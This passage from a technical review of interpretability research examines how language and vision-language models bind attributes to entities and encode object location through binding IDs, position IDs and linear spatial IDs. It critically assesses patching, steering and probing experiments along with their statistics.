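Here $e$ is the entity (Alice), $a$ is the attribute (France) and $k$ is the pair's number. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding IDs. "Alice" and "France" have the IDs for pair 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" have those for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID corresponds to Bob's.

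Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B. When they replaced the activations at "France" with those from the same slot in a text about another country, the model placed Alice in the new country's capital and still placed Bob in Bangkok. They then altered the rotary position codes so that the two names swapped positions. If the model matched names to countries by token position, its answers should have swapped too, but they hardly changed.

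In the most direct test, the researchers edited the IDs themselves. They estimated the difference between the IDs of the two pairs by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one country and subtracted it from the other. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Editing the names instead had the same effect. Editing names and countries together restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the two exchanges cancel. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence for the additive model, because if the edits merely damaged the activations, editing both names and countries would not restore accuracy.

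In a smaller LLaMA model, weighted combinations of IDs often worked as new IDs, but the model confused pairs whose IDs were close together. IDs also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with the task's own IDs, 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with IDs from a task about biographies.

Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model binds names and attributes without using binding IDs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines nine models on ten tasks and finds that looking up entities by their order of appearance works well at the start and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, the models depend more on two other mechanisms that are more precise.

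### From a description to an index to a colour

Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, looked for a counterpart in VLMs. In their main task, the model receives a picture of several coloured shapes and has to complete a sentence that already describes all but one of them. If the picture shows a red square and a blue circle, the sentence might be "This image contains a red square and a", and the model should continue with "blue circle".

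One proposal is that the model keeps features attached to the right object in three stages, using an index for each object called a position ID. Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue circle, and the model has to complete a sentence that has mentioned only the square. At the words "red square", *ID retrieval heads* attend to the square's image patches and copy its position ID. At the last token, *ID selection heads* compute the position ID of the object that the sentence has not yet described. *Feature retrieval heads* then use that ID as a query to retrieve "blue" and "circle" from the matching patches.

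To find the heads, the researchers swapped the two objects' positions in a second picture, kept the sentence the same, and copied the output of one head at a time from the second run into the first. If a head at "red square" transmits an index, the copied output points to where the blue circle is in the original picture. The model should then treat the circle as already described and name the red square again. Patching the last token in the same way identifies the selection heads. For the feature retrieval heads, the researchers changed only the colour and shape of the missing object and checked whether the copied output carried the new features.

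In Qwen2-VL, the retrieval heads are mainly in layers 12–16, the selection heads in layers 18–19 and the feature heads in layers 20–27. A separate analysis of which trials have similar activations gives nearly the same order and layers. The last token's vector mostly reflects the missing object's position in layers 18–21 and its colour and shape in layers 23–26.

The researchers next tried to steer the answer in rendered 3D scenes, each with two animals of different colours. They subtracted the average signal for one animal's index and added the average for the other. In all seven LLaVA and Qwen models, the edit worked more than 79% of the time for each of the three sets of heads. That figure is somewhat high because they tried many edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination.

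The patches themselves carry the index. When the researchers swapped the index component of the key vectors between two objects' patches, the models they tested usually gave the colour of the wrong object. The researchers made the swap before the model applied its rotary position code, so the index must be part of the visual tokens' contents. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the rotary offset between a word and a patch has little to do with how location reaches the words.

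Models also use position IDs to answer spatial questions, such as what colour the object directly left of another one is. Adding the correct object's ID, estimated from the description task, raised accuracy in five of the seven models (the other two were already near the maximum). The two tasks therefore seem to share the step from ID to colour. However, the researchers supplied the correct ID, so this experiment shows little about how a model gets from "left of" to that ID.

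The evidence from counting is harder to interpret. Disabling the 250 highest-scoring of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 heads reduced its counting accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it close to 70%. The prompt told the model to list the objects before giving the total, so the high-scoring heads may be necessary for listing the objects rather than for counting them.

### Which patches belong together

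An object usually covers many patches, and the index scheme works only if they all carry the same index. Something has to group them first. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision encoders do this, by training probes to predict from the vectors of two patches, $x$ and $y$, whether both belong to the same object. They compared a linear probe with a quadratic one:

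$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b), \qquad p_{\text{quad}} = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The quadratic probe did much better from the middle layers on, and there is a simple reason why a linear one struggles. It gives each patch a score of its own, $f$, and answers "same" when the two scores add up to more than some threshold $t$. For two square patches to count as the same object, $2f(\text{square})$ must exceed $t$, and for two circle patches, $2f(\text{circle})$ must exceed $t$. But then

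$$f(\text{square}) + f(\text{circle}) > t$$

so the probe also puts the square and the circle together. Multiplication avoids this. If square patches have the value $+1$ and circle patches $-1$, the product is $+1$ for two patches of the same object and $-1$ for a mixed pair. Attention also multiplies a query by a key, so later layers could in principle use a signal in this form.

On DINOv2-Large, an encoder that learns from images without labels or captions, the quadratic probe was right 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, and a threshold on the distance between the two embeddings scored 77.2%. The probe scored 82.9% on CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and 76.3% on an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, so the grouping depends on how an encoder is trained and not just on its architecture.

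To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the probe to isolate a "binding" component in each patch vector at layer 18, then shuffled these components among the patches. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline the objects. The average overlap between its outlines and the true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When every patch was instead given the average binding component of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also raised DINOv2's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. These results suggest that the signal is useful, but Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. The correlation between the signal and the next layer's attention was positive but modest, around 0.2 at most in the examples they show.

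Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, that some vision transformers process objects separately before comparing them. They fine-tuned encoders to judge whether two coloured shapes were identical. In CLIP's early layers, which they call the perceptual stage, attention stayed mostly within each object. Around layer 6 of 12, the relational stage began and attention shifted to links between the objects. In the early layers, they could replace the model's representation of an object's colour without disturbing that of its shape, or the reverse, because the two occupied separate linear subspaces.

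In a harder task, the model had to decide whether two pairs of shapes showed the same relation. A probe could read "same" or "different" for each pair from layer 5 onwards, but adding the corresponding direction reliably changed the model's judgment only at layer 5. Not every model had these stages. An encoder trained from scratch performed at chance on the harder task until Lepori and colleagues added training terms that rewarded separate colour and shape codes, as well as the shift in attention. Together, these terms raised test accuracy to 94.1%. The results come from models trained for the task on simple shapes aligned exactly with the patches, so they show what a vision transformer can learn but don't establish what the encoder in an ordinary VLM does.

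### An index need not be a location

Binding and localisation are different problems. An index meaning "the second object" is enough to keep "blue" with "circle", but it doesn't specify where the circle is. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs are indices of this kind, since a list of people and countries has no spatial layout. The name "position ID" suggests that the index also encodes location, but the name alone doesn't establish how much spatial information the index contains.

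Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a 2 × 2 block, which they moved around a 3 × 3 grid so that one object was always in the central cell. If the index encoded a fixed place in the picture, it should have been the same for the central object every time. In the Qwen models, it instead depended mainly on the object's place within the block, such as lower right. This preference for relative position was weaker in the LLaVA models. Such a relative index still contains spatial information, but it can't give the object's row and column on the image grid without some record of where the block is.

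Their experiment with ordinary photographs from COCO also suggests that the selection heads encode order rather than place. They had the model list the objects in each photograph and averaged the heads' output just before it named the first one. When they inserted this average in other photographs, just before the model named its second object, the model tended to name the first one again. The first object can be almost anywhere in a photograph, so an average over many photographs can hardly specify a particular place. It might represent "the first object", or possibly just "the first item on the list". *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the codes used for spatial binding as "ordering representations", which come mostly from the vision encoder. A spatial ID instead tracks an object's place in the image, so finding a binding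 index in a model is not evidence that the model has spatial IDs.

According to *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), turning a language model into a VLM also makes its binding in general less positional and more symbolic, but the exact strategy varies with the vision encoder and even between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

### Objects that share features or overlap

If two objects look exactly alike, such as two identical red cars, any tag that distinguishes them must ultimately come from their positions. Li and colleagues prove this for a transformer layer. Two patches with identical contents and identical position codes produce the same queries, keys and values, so they receive the same output from attention.

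In DINOv2 this separation weakens in the later layers. In a test picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers kept the objects apart, but later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. A probe for each patch's coordinates also became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses position to tell objects apart and then discards that information. In CLIP the accuracy of the same-object probe stays fairly level across layers, so this decline may not occur in VLMs that use CLIP.

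A larger test also finds that the same-object signal depends on both distance and class. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how likely a probe is to group two patches of one object when they lie $d$ patches apart, and fitted

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and the floor $c$ about 0.42, so the probe tends to treat patches at opposite ends of a large object as belonging to different objects. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. This gap remained when the pairs were matched for distance or for object size, and a simple measure of similarity between patches explained less than half of it. Part of the signal that appears to identify individual objects therefore identifies their class.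 Singal does not identify what causes the decline with distance, and position codes are one of several candidates.

Shared features also disrupt position IDs in VLMs. Assouel and colleagues compared pictures of objects with distinct colours and shapes to pictures that reuse a few colours and shapes, such as a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In the latter, "red" and "square" each match two objects, so the retrieval heads can easily return a mixture of indices. The index was less clear in the activations for these pictures, and accuracy fell sharply. To test whether the two effects were connected, the researchers averaged the selection heads' output for each position over correct answers on the pictures with distinct features, then inserted these averages while the model processed the pictures with shared features.

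| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, clean index inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

Inserting the clean index improved every model's accuracy, which is causal evidence that a faulty index produces some of the errors. But it recovered only 11% to 50% of the lost accuracy. Assouel and colleagues conclude that binding errors come directly from these mechanisms, which these results only partly support. Either the inserted index was an imperfect substitute, or shared features also cause errors at another step, such as when the model retrieves the colour.

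A model can also use position more explicitly, by processing one object at a time. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied models that learn to write out the coordinates of objects as they refer to them. They found that this training produces an internal search routine, and they argue that it reduces interference between objects, much as serial attention does in people.

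Overlapping objects pose a different problem, because neighbouring patches may belong to different objects while patches of one object lie far apart. Li and colleagues show a picture of overlapping deer in which their probe separates the animals and also joins disconnected parts of the same deer. The probe could not do this using only the distance between patches on the image grid, but this is a single example. Singal found that the patches of partly hidden objects were grouped together as well as those of fully visible objects of the same size, with differences of about one percentage point or less. That comparison doesn't test whether the encoder confuses a partly hidden object with whatever is in front of it.

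Position IDs have not yet been tested in a comparable way. The coloured shapes in Assouel and colleagues' pictures occupy separate grid cells, and the 3D scenes always have a clear leftmost and rightmost animal. If one animal stood directly behind another, "left" and "right" would no longer distinguish them, and the model would need an index based on depth, order or appearance.

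## A linear code for an object's place in the image

Kang and colleagues looked for a code that specifies an object's row and column in the image, which a binding index need not do. They report that in a VLM's middle layers, the activation at an object word such as "dog" has a component that varies roughly linearly with the dog's position on the image grid, and that editing this component changes the model's answer. The evidence for this causal effect is good, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret than it appears from the headline numbers.

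### Swapping a picture with its mirror image

The researchers first looked for which tokens carry left–right information, and at which layers. They patched activations from mirrored COCO-Spatial photographs into runs on the originals, one layer at a time, separately for all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, and the object words alone. When a tokenizer splits a word, as LLaVA's splits "thermometer" into "therm" and "ometer", they used the last piece.

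The score, called the belief shift, is the change in the log probability of the originally correct answer caused by the swap, divided by the change caused by mirroring the whole picture. If that log probability is −0.2 for the original photograph, −1.8 for the mirror image and −1.0 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.8 divided by 1.6, or 0.5.

Replacing the visual tokens had a strong effect in the early layers that faded with depth, while the effect of replacing all the text tokens grew in later layers. Replacing only the object words had almost no effect outside a narrow band of middle layers, probably because the token for "dog" does not yet contain the dog's position before this band, and after it other tokens already hold what the model needs to answer.

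Swapping the same number of random text tokens had a much smaller but nonzero effect. Including the immediate neighbours of the object words made the swap slightly more effective, so a little of the information seems to spread to them.

A second control, in which the researchers changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, is less helpful. The belief shift then ranged from about −20 to 20, which they interpret as noise and take as a sign that mirroring isolates spatial information. But recolouring hardly affects whether the model answers "left" or "right", so the denominator of the score is close to zero and even a tiny change can produce a huge value. Comparing the raw changes in log probability would have been fairer.

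Kang and colleagues also used about 100 pairs of images in which the objects stay in place but exchange colours. In their example, swapping the activation at "backpack" now had no effect, as expected if that word carries the backpack's place, which is the same in both images. Swapping the activations at the colour words did change the answer, at the same middle layers. They suggest that each colour word also carries a location, and that the model pairs a colour with an object by matching their locations. An abstract binding index shared by the colour and the object would produce the same result, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

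### From activations to spatial IDs

Mirror swapping replaces the whole activation at "dog". To isolate the part that depends on the object's place, Kang and colleagues made synthetic pictures with 55 rendered objects from Objaverse, a library of 3D models. They placed 90 pairs of these objects on a 4 × 4 grid over random natural backgrounds, in four sizes and every possible arrangement, which gives $90 \times 4 \times 16 \times 15 = 86{,}400$ images.

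Let $\phi_L^{(o)}(i,j)$ be the activation at the word for object $o$, at layer $L$, when the object is in column $i$ and row $j$ of an $m \times m$ grid. The first step is to average over all the places:

$$\bar\phi_L^{(o)} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\phi_L^{(o)}(i,j)$$

This average represents "dog" regardless of where the dog is. Subtracting it leaves the part that changes with the dog's place, and averaging that remainder over $N$ objects gives the spatial ID:

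$$\Delta_L(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\Big[\phi_L^{(o)}(i,j) - \bar\phi_L^{(o)}\Big]$$

There are 16 of these vectors per layer, one for each cell of the grid, and they are meant to apply to any object. The horizontal direction is the average difference between an ID and another further to its left in the same row:

$$h_L = \frac{1}{m\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{j}\sum_{i_1>i_2}\big[\Delta_L(i_1,j)-\Delta_L(i_2,j)\big]$$

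The vertical direction $v_L$ is calculated the same way, with rows in place of columns. With four columns, the inner sum weights them by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The slope of a least-squares line through four evenly spaced points uses weights in the same proportions, so $h_L$ is the direction of the best straight-line trend across the picture.

The example below illustrates the procedure on a 2 × 2 grid. Its numbers are invented, and each activation has two entries instead of thousands.

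| Place | "dog" | "dog" minus its mean (5, 6) | "cat" | "cat" minus its mean (1, 9) | Spatial ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 8) | (−2, 2) | (−3, 11) | (−4, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Top right | (7, 8) | (2, 2) | (5, 11) | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Bottom left | (3, 4) | (−2, −2) | (−3, 7) | (−4, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| Bottom right | (7, 4) | (2, −2) | (5, 7) | (4, −2) | (3, −2) |

The raw activations for "dog" and "cat" look unrelated, but they have the same pattern after we subtract the means. Moving from left to right adds $h = (6, 0)$ to the ID, and moving from top to bottom adds $v = (0, -4)$. To make the model treat a dog at the top left as if it were at the top right, we would add the difference between those two IDs, $(6, 0)$, to its activation of $(3, 8)$. This gives $(9, 8)$, but the true activation for a dog at the top right is $(7, 8)$. The edit goes in the right direction but overshoots,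 because the shared ID averages the dog's small horizontal step with the cat's larger one. A shared ID works better when these steps are similar across objects.

In the real models, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid when projected onto $h_L$ and $v_L$ at the middle layers, and the activation for the word "left" lies closer to the leftmost IDs. Some of this order, such as the rightward trend along $h_L$, is guaranteed because the researchers computed the axes from the same IDs they then projected. It is more informative that the two axes together explain roughly half or more of the variation among the IDs, and that the IDs hardly change whether the researchers use 6, 20 or 56 object pairs. IDs from objects of different sizes also cluster by place, although the axes explain 10–20% less of their variation. The remaining variation may be noise or part of a code that isn't a flat grid. In a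 few of the eleven models, $h_L$ and $v_L$ are strongly correlated, which suggests that those models partly confuse the two directions.

The IDs also depend little on the question. When the researchers asked "Is there an x or y in the image?", the IDs fell in nearly the same places as when they asked about left and right. The model therefore attaches a location to the word even when the question doesn't ask for one.

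Song and colleagues tested readability more strictly. They extracted similar location IDs from scenes of simple coloured shapes, subtracting the average for each kind of object, such as "red circle". The IDs predicted locations in held-out examples better than IDs fitted to shuffled labels.

### Why attention might produce a linear code

Kang and colleagues sketch why such a code could arise in many different models. Suppose that the vector of patch $p$ is a sum of its contents $s_p$, a position code $\psi(p)$ that a matrix $P$ maps into the model's activation space, and a small remainder:

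$$x_p = s_p + P\,\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p$$

Now suppose an attention head at the word "dog" puts all its weight on the one patch that shows the dog, $p^*$. The head adds $W_{\text{out}}W_V x_{p^*}$ to the word, which contains a copy of the dog's appearance and a copy of its position code, both multiplied by the same fixed matrices. Subtracting the average over all placements removes the appearance, which is the same everywhere. What remains is

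$$\Delta_L(i,j) \approx M\big(\psi(i,j) - \bar\psi\big), \qquad M = W_{\text{out}}W_V P$$

The spatial ID is then a linear transformation of the position code. Because $M$ does not depend on the object, a dog and a cat in the same place get the same ID. If several heads do this, their matrices add. The final step can also be linear. When the weights for "left" minus those for "right" line up with the horizontal part of $\Delta_L$, the model's score for "left" relative to "right" rises steadily as the dog moves left.

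To test the sketch, the researchers fitted a linear map from the leading components of three models' position codes to the models' spatial IDs. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of variation that the map reproduces.

| Model | $R^2$, two components | $R^2$, three components |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.605 | 0.903 |

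These values are high for so few components, but the researchers scored the map on the same IDs they used to fit it. With 16 places, three arbitrary predictors would explain about a fifth of the variation by chance. Two components also do much worse than three, which is odd because a flat grid has only two dimensions. Kang and colleagues suggest that the third component represents distance from the centre. One component may instead represent the average of the position codes, because their formula doesn't subtract that average first.

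They describe the assumptions of the sketch as very weak, since VLMs add position information by design. That is fair for LLaVA, whose encoder adds a position vector to each patch. But in a model that uses only rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the copied values $W_V x_p$ are not rotated, so the architecture does not supply the term $P\psi(p)$. Earlier layers must have computed it and written it into the patch.

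### Temporal IDs and scenes described in words

Results from video models also suggest that a transformed position code is only part of the explanation. Kang and colleagues repeated their experiments with time in place of horizontal position. For the mirror swap, they took scene questions from MVBench, a video test set, and reversed the order of the frames. The results were noisier than for photographs, but the object words again had their largest effect in the middle layers.

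The researchers then made synthetic videos of eight frames and derived a temporal ID for each frame in the same way as a spatial ID. In LLaVA-Video, "before" lay closer to the early frames' IDs than "after" did, and adding a later frame's ID while the model processed real videos made the answer "after" more likely. In a small test with three positions and eight frames, the spatial and temporal directions were well separated. The temporal IDs don't form an evenly spaced line, because across the video models tested, those for the last frame or frames tend to lie far from the others. The researchers suspect this is because many questions in the training data, such as whether a person left the room, can be answered mostly from the final frame.

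Qwen2.5-VL has an explicit code for time in its MRoPE coordinates, but LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 do not. They receive a sentence giving the video's length and number of frames. Their patches contain no temporal $\psi$ for attention to copy, so the sketch can't explain their temporal IDs, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The frames still arrive in order, so the models can presumably infer time from the token sequence.

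Scenes described in words raise the same difficulty. Song and colleagues replaced the picture with a written description, which has no image grid, and still found usable location IDs at the object words, both in VLMs and in the text-only language models they were built from. When there is a photograph, a VLM may well copy the dog's location from a position code to the word "dog". But language models can evidently build a similar code from other evidence, and they had some of that ability before they were trained on images.

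### Steering with spatial IDs

To test whether the code affects answers, Kang and colleagues added spatial IDs to object words while models answered questions about real photographs. They first used 100 COCO images that show one object to the left or right of another. According to their conference slides, they edited only the word for the object being located. Adding the rightmost column's ID made "right" more likely, and adding the leftmost column's ID made "left" more likely, whatever the model had answered before the edit.

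The edits also changed answers to other questions about the flat picture. With the second object on the left, moving the first object's ID to the right raised the probability of "far" and lowered that of "near". When the model was asked whether an object stood between two others, moving its ID closer to the middle made "yes" more likely. In LLaVA, horizontal edits did not change answers about "above" and "below", and vertical edits did not change answers about "left" and "right", although vertical edits did change answers about depth. Because all these edits are large, their selectivity is some of the best evidence that the directions mean what the researchers say they mean.

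The main experiment covers eleven VLMs and all of COCO-Spatial. For each photograph, Kang and colleagues chose the edit most likely to reverse the model's preferred answer and counted a swap if that answer changed. They give the median swap rate as 64.4% in one place and 64.6% in another, compared with 29.5% for noise. They also report that spatial IDs have an average influence 43.6% above chance, a separate statistic from the gap of about 35 percentage points between the two medians.

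### How large the edits are

A noise vector that changes almost three answers in ten must be large. The edit to an object word with activation $x$ is

$$x' = x + \Delta_L(i,j) - \Delta_L(m-1-i,\,j), \qquad \|\Delta_L\| = \alpha\|x\|, \qquad \alpha = 5$$

so the researchers add the ID for one place and subtract the ID for its mirror image. They first stretch each ID to five times the length of the word's own activation. Both the main text and the appendix justify this by saying that subtracting the opposite ID brings the length back to roughly what it was.

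That would be true if the two IDs pointed in nearly the same direction. But spatial IDs are deviations from an average, so the IDs for the left and right sides point largely in opposite directions, and subtracting one reinforces the other. Take an ideal 4 × 4 grid with perpendicular axes of equal length. For the outer columns, the edit is then between 7.1 and 9.5 times as long as the original activation:

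$$5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.1 \;\text{ (top and bottom rows)}, \qquad 5 \cdot \frac{6}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 9.5 \;\text{ (middle rows)}$$

The next layers rescale their inputs before processing them, so little of the original activation remains after such an edit. The edit is closer to replacing the word "dog" with a location than to shifting the dog's encoded position. According to the appendix, the researchers tried several strengths and settled on five, but the appendix gives no swap rates for the weaker ones. It is also unclear whether the noise edits subtract a second vector too. If they don't, the noise edits are smaller than many of the spatial edits, and the comparison favours the spatial IDs.

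The choice of layers also favours them. The researchers steered at each layer from the ninth to about two thirds of the way through the model, then reported the three with the largest spatial effect. The noise figures come from those same three layers, not from the layers where noise had the largest effect.

The spatial IDs must still push answers in a particular direction. An edit that only destroyed the model's information about the two objects would make its answers random and reverse about half of them, but the median was 64%. A further control in the appendix shows that this argument doesn't hold for every model. The researchers extracted IDs either from the object words or from the words "left" and "right" in the question, and applied each kind at both sites. The table gives the percentage of answers swapped.

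| Model | Object-word IDs, applied to object words | Object-word IDs, applied to "left" and "right" | "Left"/"right" IDs, applied to object words | "Left"/"right" IDs, applied to "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

In every model, the edit works best when it uses IDs from object words and changes object words. In the two LLaVA models, however, even this combination swaps fewer than half of the answers, so the evidence from them depends entirely on the comparison with the other columns and with noise. Position also matters outside the object words. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* (2026) locates the dominant spatial signal in the vision encoder.

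Song and colleagues ran a separate steering experiment with stricter controls. Using scenes of coloured shapes, they swapped the locations of the two objects in the question within the models' activations. To do this, they used the difference between the two objects' IDs, without first scaling it to a multiple of the activation's length. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 75.0% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, 93.8% for InternVL3.5-8B and 87.5% for Pixtral-12B. Random vectors of the same length, IDs with shuffled labels and directions at right angles to the true one all had much less effect. When the models read a description of the scene instead of seeing it, the rates were 53.6%, 87.0% and 82.3%. The scenes are far simpler than COCO photographs, but together the two studies are convincing evidence that location codes at object words can determine the answer.

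### Using spatial IDs to trace errors

If a model relies on spatial IDs, its mistakes should coincide with wrong IDs. Kang and colleagues checked this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the two models that made the most errors on COCO-Spatial. For each question, they projected the activations of the two object words onto the spatial axes and compared the horizontal gap between them with the true gap. In both models, the projected gap deviated in the wrong direction more often when the answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that the errors do not come from the later, language-based steps, which use the locations passed to them. This is better evidence than steering that the model ordinarily uses spatial IDs, because nobody edited the model. It is still a correlation, and a fault early in the processing could corrupt both the ID and some other signal that the answer depends on.

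To find out where the wrong IDs come from, the researchers blurred either the object or one of four other regions of the photograph. Their measure simplifies to

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_r P_{\text{blur } r} - P_{\text{blur object}}$$

where $P$ is the score of the correct answer and $r$ runs over the other regions. A negative value means that blurring some other part of the picture did more damage than blurring the object. LLaVA's wrong answers had significantly lower values than its correct ones, and Kang and colleagues conclude that its vision encoder probably fails to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they place its fault later, in the transfer of location from image to words.

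The inference about LLaVA is shaky because misdirected attention could produce the same result as a bad encoder. Even if the encoder represented the dog perfectly, the answer would depend more on other parts of the picture if the word "dog" attended to the wrong patches. The conclusion about Llama rests on failing to find a difference, which is weaker evidence than finding one.

In a follow-up on synthetic pictures, Kang and colleagues inserted the correct spatial ID at the object words and measured how much accuracy improved. LLaVA gained 13.4% from insertions at layer 1. Llama gained about 1% from insertions at middle layers, but it had less room to improve. They take LLaVA's gain as support for blaming the encoder, but an ID inserted at the word bypasses both the encoder and the transfer, so it would help whichever was at fault. Inserting correct IDs at LLaVA's middle or later layers did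 little, although steering had its greatest effect at the middle ones, and this discrepancy is unexplained. The researchers call their diagnosis preliminary, and its best-supported part is the association between wrong IDs and wrong answers.

### Training a model to form better spatial IDs

Among the eleven VLMs, those that scored higher on COCO-Spatial were also easier to steer, after allowing for the effect of noise. This suggested to Kang and colleagues that clearer spatial IDs might make a model more accurate. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on synthetic pictures like those used to extract the IDs.

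The researchers grouped 15 pictures of the same object in different places and subtracted the group's average activation at the object word from each picture's activation there. The difference is the model's current ID for that picture. To the usual loss for predicting the answer, they added a loss at layer 11 based on the cosine similarity between the current ID and the true ID. They trained only the MLPs in the last six blocks of the vision encoder and froze the rest of the model. A control run used the usual loss alone.

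| Training steps | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Spatial accuracy, control | 77% | 83% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| COCO-Spatial accuracy, with spatial-ID loss | 77% | 83% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| Spatial-ID loss | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The two runs perform equally well until step 1,600. By then the ordinary loss is below 0.01 in both, so the control has almost nothing left to learn from the synthetic pictures. In the other run, the spatial-ID loss continues to fall, and accuracy on real photographs rises as it does. Six percentage points is a useful gain for such a small intervention, but it is modest evidence about the mechanism, because the comparison has only one run of each kind and no control in which the extra loss teaches location in some other form. Any additional supervision about object location might have had a similar effect.

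### Larger models and longer answers

Kang and colleagues studied only simple questions about space and time, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and leave open whether larger models work the same way. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, extended the test to ten VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions about which quadrant of the picture contains an object, with four lettered options. They averaged the activations at the object word for each quadrant and added five times the difference between two of these averages. They measured how often this moved the answer to the intended quadrant, and subtracted the rate for random vectors of the same length.

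The edit had an effect in every model when the prompt asked for only a letter, though the effect was again close to zero in the early layers. It peaked at 0.325 in Janus-Pro-7B, so the edit produced the intended answer 32.5 percentage points more often than noise did. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the largest model, the peak was 0.089. In the layers that Wang and Xu compare across prompts, the effect also shrank with size within each family, for example from 0.236 in InternVL3-8B to 0.097 in InternVL3-14B. That could mean larger models rely less on this code, or only that the same edit is relatively weaker in them.

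The prompt mattered as much as the model. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", the effect at the object word fell to 0.006 or less in eight of the ten models. A prompt that told the model to describe where it sees the object restored a positive effect in all ten. The effect was measured at the token right after the prompt, when a model that reasons first would not yet be choosing a letter, so the drop may not mean that step-by-step reasoning stops the answer from depending on the spatial ID.

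Their own checks support a milder interpretation. When they let three models reason first and then applied the edit just before the answer letter, the intended letter became more probable. In three models that could still do the task when prompted to answer step by step, steering towards wrong quadrants lowered the accuracy of full answers by 13 to 16 points. But Janus, which had the largest response to the edit, showed no change in accuracy when it wrote out a complete answer.

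## The route from the image to a spatial answer

Spatial IDs sit at the object words in a VLM's middle layers. Some part of the model must supply the dog's position to the word "dog", and the last token must pick it up afterwards. A full account would identify which part of the model the position information comes from, which tokens carry it at each layer, and which tokens the last token reads when the model produces "left" or "right". Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about another. For example, if replacing the visual tokens at some layer changes the answer, those tokens carried position information at that layer. But the information could have come from the vision encoder or from the order in which the tokens enter the language model, and the last token could have read it from the visual tokens or from words that had already copied it.

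Recent studies seem to contradict each other, but most of their findings are compatible because the researchers edited different things and asked the models different questions. One study finds position information spread over the image background, another finds it in the words of the question, and a third finds that a model can still name the side an object is on after the object's visual tokens are removed.

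### The encoder's position code as the source

A photograph gives the language model three possible sources for left and right: the contents of the patches, the position code that the vision encoder attaches to each patch, and the order and position numbers of the visual tokens in the language model. Flipping the photograph changes all of them together. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* describes experiments that change one at a time. In the main one, every pixel stays in place and the researchers renumber the columns inside the vision encoder:

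$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

Here $w$ is a patch's column and $W$ is the number of columns. In a grid of 24 columns, a dog in column 3 gets the position code of column 20. The researchers then check whether the model gives the same answer as it does when they flip the photograph itself.

The test used 383 left–right questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about ordinary photographs. With the edit, the two answers agreed on 93.2% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without it, they agreed on between 6.3% and 19.8%.

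This result is partly predictable from the architecture, because renumbering the columns is close to moving the patches. It is more informative about the language model, which still receives the visual tokens in their original order with their original position numbers. The answers changed anyway, so the language model does not take left and right from that order or those numbers.

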